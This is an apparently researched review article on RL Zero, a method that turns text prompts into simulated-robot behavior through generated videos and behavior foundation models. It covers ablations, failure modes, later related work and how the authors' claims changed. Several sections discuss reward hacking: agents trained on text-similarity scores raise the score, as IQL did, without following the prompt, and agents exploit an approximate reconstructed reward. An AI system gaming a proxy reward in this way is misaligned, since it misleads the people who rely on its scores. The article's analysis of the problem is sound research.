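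The researchers set the network's target to the z that RL Zero's imitation step computes from the states in the clip, which is always the same for the same states. Different z's can lead to the same behavior, so using the z that had produced the clip would have given the network several right answers for similar clips.

On Walker, this shortcut won 23 of 35 comparisons (65.7%), while the full method won 32 (91.4%). The shortcut matched the full method on lunges and did slightly better on cartwheels, but it won only one of five comparisons for "run like a human" and none for "crawl like a worm". It also produces no video for the user to inspect.

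Restoring the logarithm to the reward, which requires training a discriminator for each prompt, made almost no difference overall. The version with the logarithm won 103 comparisons, or 82.4%. It won more than the version without the logarithm on Stickman (27 versus 24) and fewer on Cheetah (22 versus 24).

The choice of behavior foundation model mattered more. The researchers replaced Forward-Backward with PSM, another method based on successor measures, and repeated the 19 prompts for Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah. The win rate fell from 84.2% to 71.6%, a drop about twice as large as the gap between RL Zero and GenRL in the main test. For "run like a human", PSM won two of five comparisons, while Forward-Backward had won all five.

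### Where it fails

The video generator is small, with 43 million parameters, and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When it fails to depict the requested behavior, RL Zero has nothing useful to imitate. Sikchi and colleagues show such failures for a kick by Walker, a bunny hop by Quadruped, a front roll by Cheetah, and Stickman raising its hands while standing in place.

None of these four is among the 25 test prompts. When Sikchi and coauthors chose those prompts, a key consideration was whether the generator could produce a reasonable video, so the 83.2% was measured on prompts that had in effect already been screened. GenRL also benefited from this selection because it uses the same generator, but the similarity methods don't use generated video. RL Zero would probably have scored lower on a random sample of requests.

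Other failures come from the search for matching frames. SigLIP compares whole pictures, so objects in the background of a YouTube clip can make it pick the wrong frame. It can also confuse a body's head with its legs, which look similar on a simple figure. For example, if it matched a headstand with frames of Stickman standing upright, the BFM would receive the wrong body states and RL Zero would choose a policy for standing.

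A user can catch both kinds of failure before the agent moves by watching the generated video and then looking at the recorded frames the search chose. Sikchi, Niekum and coauthors ruled out prompts this way, using the videos alone.

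## How the claims about supervision and reward hacking fared, 2024 to 2026

Sikchi, Niekum and their coauthors posted the first version on 7 December 2024 as *RL Zero: Zero-Shot Language to Behaviors without any Supervision*. They kept that title for a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. By June 2025 they had replaced "without any Supervision" with the narrower "Without In-Domain Supervision", and the paper appeared at NeurIPS under the new title.

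Sikchi and colleagues also rewrote the abstract. In the workshop version, they called RL Zero a "completely unsupervised alternative" and gave reward hacking as one reason to want it. In the NeurIPS version, they claim only that the agent learns from unlabeled interactions and leave out reward hacking, although they still discuss it in the paper.

### What each part learned from

The original title was too broad. RL Zero can connect the word "lunge" with a picture of a lunge only because InternVideo2 and SigLIP learned from videos and images that came with text. In the authors' defense, nobody wrote that text for RL Zero, and the same two models serve every simulated body. The other parts learned from the following material:

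| Part | Training material | Guidance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Video generator | Recordings of each body, with InternVideo2's embeddings | No captions |
| BFM for Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah | 5 million steps of exploration per body | None |
| BFM for Stickman | 10 million steps of exploration and 2 million from agents pursuing rewards | Two reward functions |
| BFM for HumEnv | Practice in simulation and motion capture | Recordings of human movement |

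The narrower title fits Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah well, but its fit for Stickman is less clear. Sikchi and colleagues added recordings of two agents trained on ordinary rewards, because exploration alone found few meaningful behaviors. The authors attribute this to the size of Stickman's action space, but Quadruped's is larger (12 numbers against 10) and Quadruped needed no such recordings. The main text lists the two agents' tasks as walking and running, while the appendix lists running and standing.

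Stickman's BFM never received those reward values, and none of the six Stickman prompts was for standing, walking or running. Sikchi and colleagues give task labels on recorded behavior and expert demonstrations of the requested tasks as examples of in-domain supervision, and Stickman had neither. But someone had to write rewards for the Stickman environment, and a sixth of its data came from agents pursuing those rewards.

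HumEnv's BFM, which other researchers had trained, relied much more on people. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) explains that undirected exploration with such a complicated body is unlikely to produce useful data, and that the resulting policies may have little to do with the tasks people care about. The motion capture used in training needed no task labels, but it showed the model how people move. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings as "expert real-human trajectories". Five of that paper's six authors also worked on RL Zero. One of the seven video clips for HumEnv showed running, which a large collection of human movement almost certainly includes.

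### The argument against reward hacking

In the 2025 version, Sikchi and colleagues write that agents can hack rewards from vision-language models, whereas imitation has a unique solution. They conclude that RL Zero "bypasses" reward hacking.

An agent trained to maximize SigLIP's similarity score for "do lunges" can get a high return from any posture that scores highly, whether or not a person would call it a lunge. Distribution matching prevents this, because a perfect match requires the agent to spend the same share of its time in each state as the demonstration does. Switching to a posture that SigLIP scores too highly would make the match worse.

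An appendix to the paper supports the complaint about similarity scores. The researchers used InternVideo2 to measure how closely a video of each behavior resembled its prompt. IQL, which had trained on InternVideo2's scores, had the highest average at 0.936, ahead of RL Zero at 0.933 and the TD3 baseline at 0.908. Yet GPT-4o preferred IQL's behavior to the baseline's less than half the time. On Cheetah's "stand in place like a dog", IQL scored 0.98 and lost all five comparisons. The gaps in similarity are small, but the results show that an agent can improve its score without following the prompt any better.

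RL Zero also uses SigLIP, but only to look up recorded frames. No policy is trained to maximize SigLIP's score, so training cannot steer the agent toward SigLIP's mistakes. But the search picks the highest-scoring frame from millions of observations, so it can still return one that SigLIP scores too high.

### What matching leaves open

If the generator draws the wrong movement or the search picks the wrong frames, even a perfect match will reproduce the mistake. The order of events can also be lost, because a visitation distribution does not record it. The velocities in each state help with a single movement such as a lunge, but they do not specify whether Stickman should punch before or after kneeling.

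Besides, RL Zero maximizes a substitute reward rather than computing an exact match. In the earlier two-state example, that reward kept the agent at the bottom of the lunge. The uniqueness argument applies to exact matching, so it doesn't rule out this failure.

The BFM might not contain the matching policy. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) cite RL Zero among methods for specifying more complex behavior. They point out that Forward-Backward learns policies that are each optimal for some reward. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so training may produce only deterministic policies, but matching a distribution can require randomness.

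Suppose again that an agent can only stand or be at the bottom of a lunge, and that the demonstration spends 80% of its time standing. A policy that always makes the same choice in the same state will end up either staying in one position or alternating between the two, so in the long run it stands 100%, 50% or 0% of the time. A policy with some randomness could reach 80% by going down with probability 0.25 whenever it is standing and always coming straight back up. The problem may be milder in Walker, which has many more states, because even a policy without randomness can pass through many of them.

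Bagatella and colleagues propose adding a bonus for randomness during training. The length of z then controls how random the policy is, from uniformly random at zero to almost deterministic near the maximum. They prove that, with exact training, some z comes as close as desired to the best possible result for any differentiable function of the visitation distribution, which covers distribution matching. Finding this z requires a search after the task is given, whereas RL Zero only averages features.

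Even a policy that copied the video exactly might not do what the user meant. Someone who types "do lunges" may want ten lunges, or lunges across the room, while the generated video shows a figure lunging on the spot. The uniqueness claim concerns the step from video to behavior, but a sentence can correspond to many acceptable videos, and Sikchi and colleagues call prompts "inherently ambiguous". RL Zero avoids one common route to reward hacking, training an agent against a text-similarity score, but the claim that it bypasses reward hacking altogether is too strong.

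### Inspecting the video first

The authors' partial answer to wrong or ambiguous videos is that a person can look at them. They describe RL Zero as a promising approach to "an interpretable link connecting humans to RL agents". A user who wanted lunges across the room could see that the figure in the video stays in place and rewrite the prompt before the agent moves. The user can also check the matched frames, whereas a similarity reward offers nothing comparable to inspect.

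However, a good video doesn't guarantee a good policy. Nobody can tell from the resulting z whether Walker will keep lunging or stop halfway. The video is also much shorter than the 1,000-step episode, and it doesn't show how well the BFM has learned the movement. Even on prompts that the authors had screened, GPT-4o preferred the baseline in 21 of the 125 comparisons, though some of those verdicts may be mistakes.

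Sikchi and colleagues write that the check lets a person judge the agent's chances of success "to a certain extent", but they report no test with users. Such a test could show people the video and the matched frames, ask whether they expect to be satisfied with the behavior, then show them the behavior and compare their predictions with their opinions of it.

### How good is the first policy?

RL Zero's speed depends on the BFM producing a good policy immediately. The 2025 RL Zero paper describes BFM policies as near-optimal for any reward, within the limits of the model's capacity. But in April 2025, three of its authors, including Niekum, and researchers at Meta reported that these policies are often suboptimal and that a short period of practice improves them by 10–40% (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025, *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*).

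They tested four kinds of BFM on 64 tasks with known rewards, 45 of them for HumEnv. One of their methods, LoLA, starts with the z that the BFM's formula gives for a reward. It samples several nearby z's, runs each one's policy for a while from the same state, and moves toward the z's whose policies get more reward. The BFM's networks don't change. Within 20 episodes, LoLA raised performance by about 10% on the simpler bodies and 40% on HumEnv.

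The BFMs therefore already contained better policies than the formula had picked. The paper attributes the formula's worse choices to two familiar limits: features that cannot express the whole reward, and training data with few of the states that the reward favors.

Another experiment is relevant to reward hacking. The researchers searched for a better z using the BFM's reconstruction of the reward instead of the true reward. When the agent practiced in the simulator, its performance on the real task sometimes fell. They suspect that the reconstruction is less accurate in states missing from the original data, so maximizing it leads the agent further from the task. RL Zero doesn't involve this practice, but it also relies on a reward that the BFM can only approximate.

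LoLA would not easily fix RL Zero's policies, because it needs the true reward to score each attempt and nobody has a true reward for lunges. One could score attempts by how well they match the projected frames, but this would only bring the agent closer to the video. LoLA also has to reset the agent to arbitrary states, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a real robot.

Jajoo and colleagues returned to the question of what BFM features can express. Their method, RLDP, trains the features to predict the next state's features from the current ones and the agent's action. On its own, this training makes the features of different states increasingly alike, which reduces the range of rewards they can represent. The researchers counter this with the same kind of orthonormality penalty that Forward-Backward uses. They then compared RLDP with Forward-Backward, PSM and an untrained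 network on 16 standard tasks, where the maximum score is 1,000:

| Task | Untrained features | Forward-Backward | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 392 | 918 | 900 | 890 |
| Walker, walk | 194 | 779 | 876 | 780 |
| Walker, run | 75 | 381 | 451 | 334 |
| Cheetah, run | 32 | 129 | 182 | 157 |
| Quadruped, jump | 191 | 567 | 550 | 733 |
| Average of all 16 tasks | 170 | 576 | 580 | 586 |

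Training the features clearly helps, but the three trained methods have almost the same average. All three do well at standing and much worse at running. RL Zero won all five comparisons for Walker's "run like a human", but the baseline was weak. Forward-Backward's score of 381 suggests that Walker could run considerably better, although these BFMs used 512 features and RL Zero's used 128.

RLDP had a clearer advantage when the recordings covered less varied behavior, beating all its rivals, including Forward-Backward, on five of six tasks. Forward-Backward has to estimate the consequences of actions its policies would choose, even if those actions are missing from the recordings, whereas RLDP's features depend only on recorded actions. Someone using RL Zero on a physical robot would probably have limited data too, because millions of steps of random exploration could wear out or break the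 machine.

### Real robots and objects

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a related Forward-Backward model in simulation and transferred it to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. Without retraining, the robot performed dances, moved into requested poses and carried out actions specified by rewards, such as crouching and raising its arms.

The researchers suggest that the reward interface would suit language prompts but report no experiment with language. They did use real videos, estimating the person's motion and adapting it to the robot's body, whereas RL Zero searches its recordings for similar pictures. The G1 also follows motions in the right order, because it computes a new z at each moment from the next few states of the demonstration. RL Zero could in principle treat its projected frames the same way.

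BFM-Zero needed plenty of human guidance. Li and colleagues used 40 several-minute motion-capture recordings and wrote penalties to discourage movements that might damage the robot. They also compared the model with an idealized version that had complete information about a simulated robot. The practical model was 2.5% worse at following motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at maximizing rewards. The tests on the real robot were mostly demonstrations, without success rates. In one, the robot had to balance on one leg with a 4 kg weight attached to its torso. The first policy failed within five seconds, but after a search for a better z, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

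*Zero-WAM* (2026) is closer to RL Zero in what the user provides, since it accepts either a sentence or a video of a person. It controls robots that handle objects, and it can attempt a new task without robot data for that task or changes to the model. But it was trained on 74,200 pairs of robot recordings and human videos, covering 8,600 tasks. A program made the human videos from the robot recordings, which saved much of the labor, but the system still learned from examples of tasks in the robot's own domain.

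*Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) notes that the network B in the G1's BFM controller receives only the state of the robot's own body. B therefore cannot represent a reward that depends on the position of a door or a cube. RL Zero's BFM for Walker has the same limitation. If someone asked the Walker agent to push a cube, the generated video might show the cube moving, but the projected states would describe only the body. The agent could copy the pushing motion perfectly without touching the cube.
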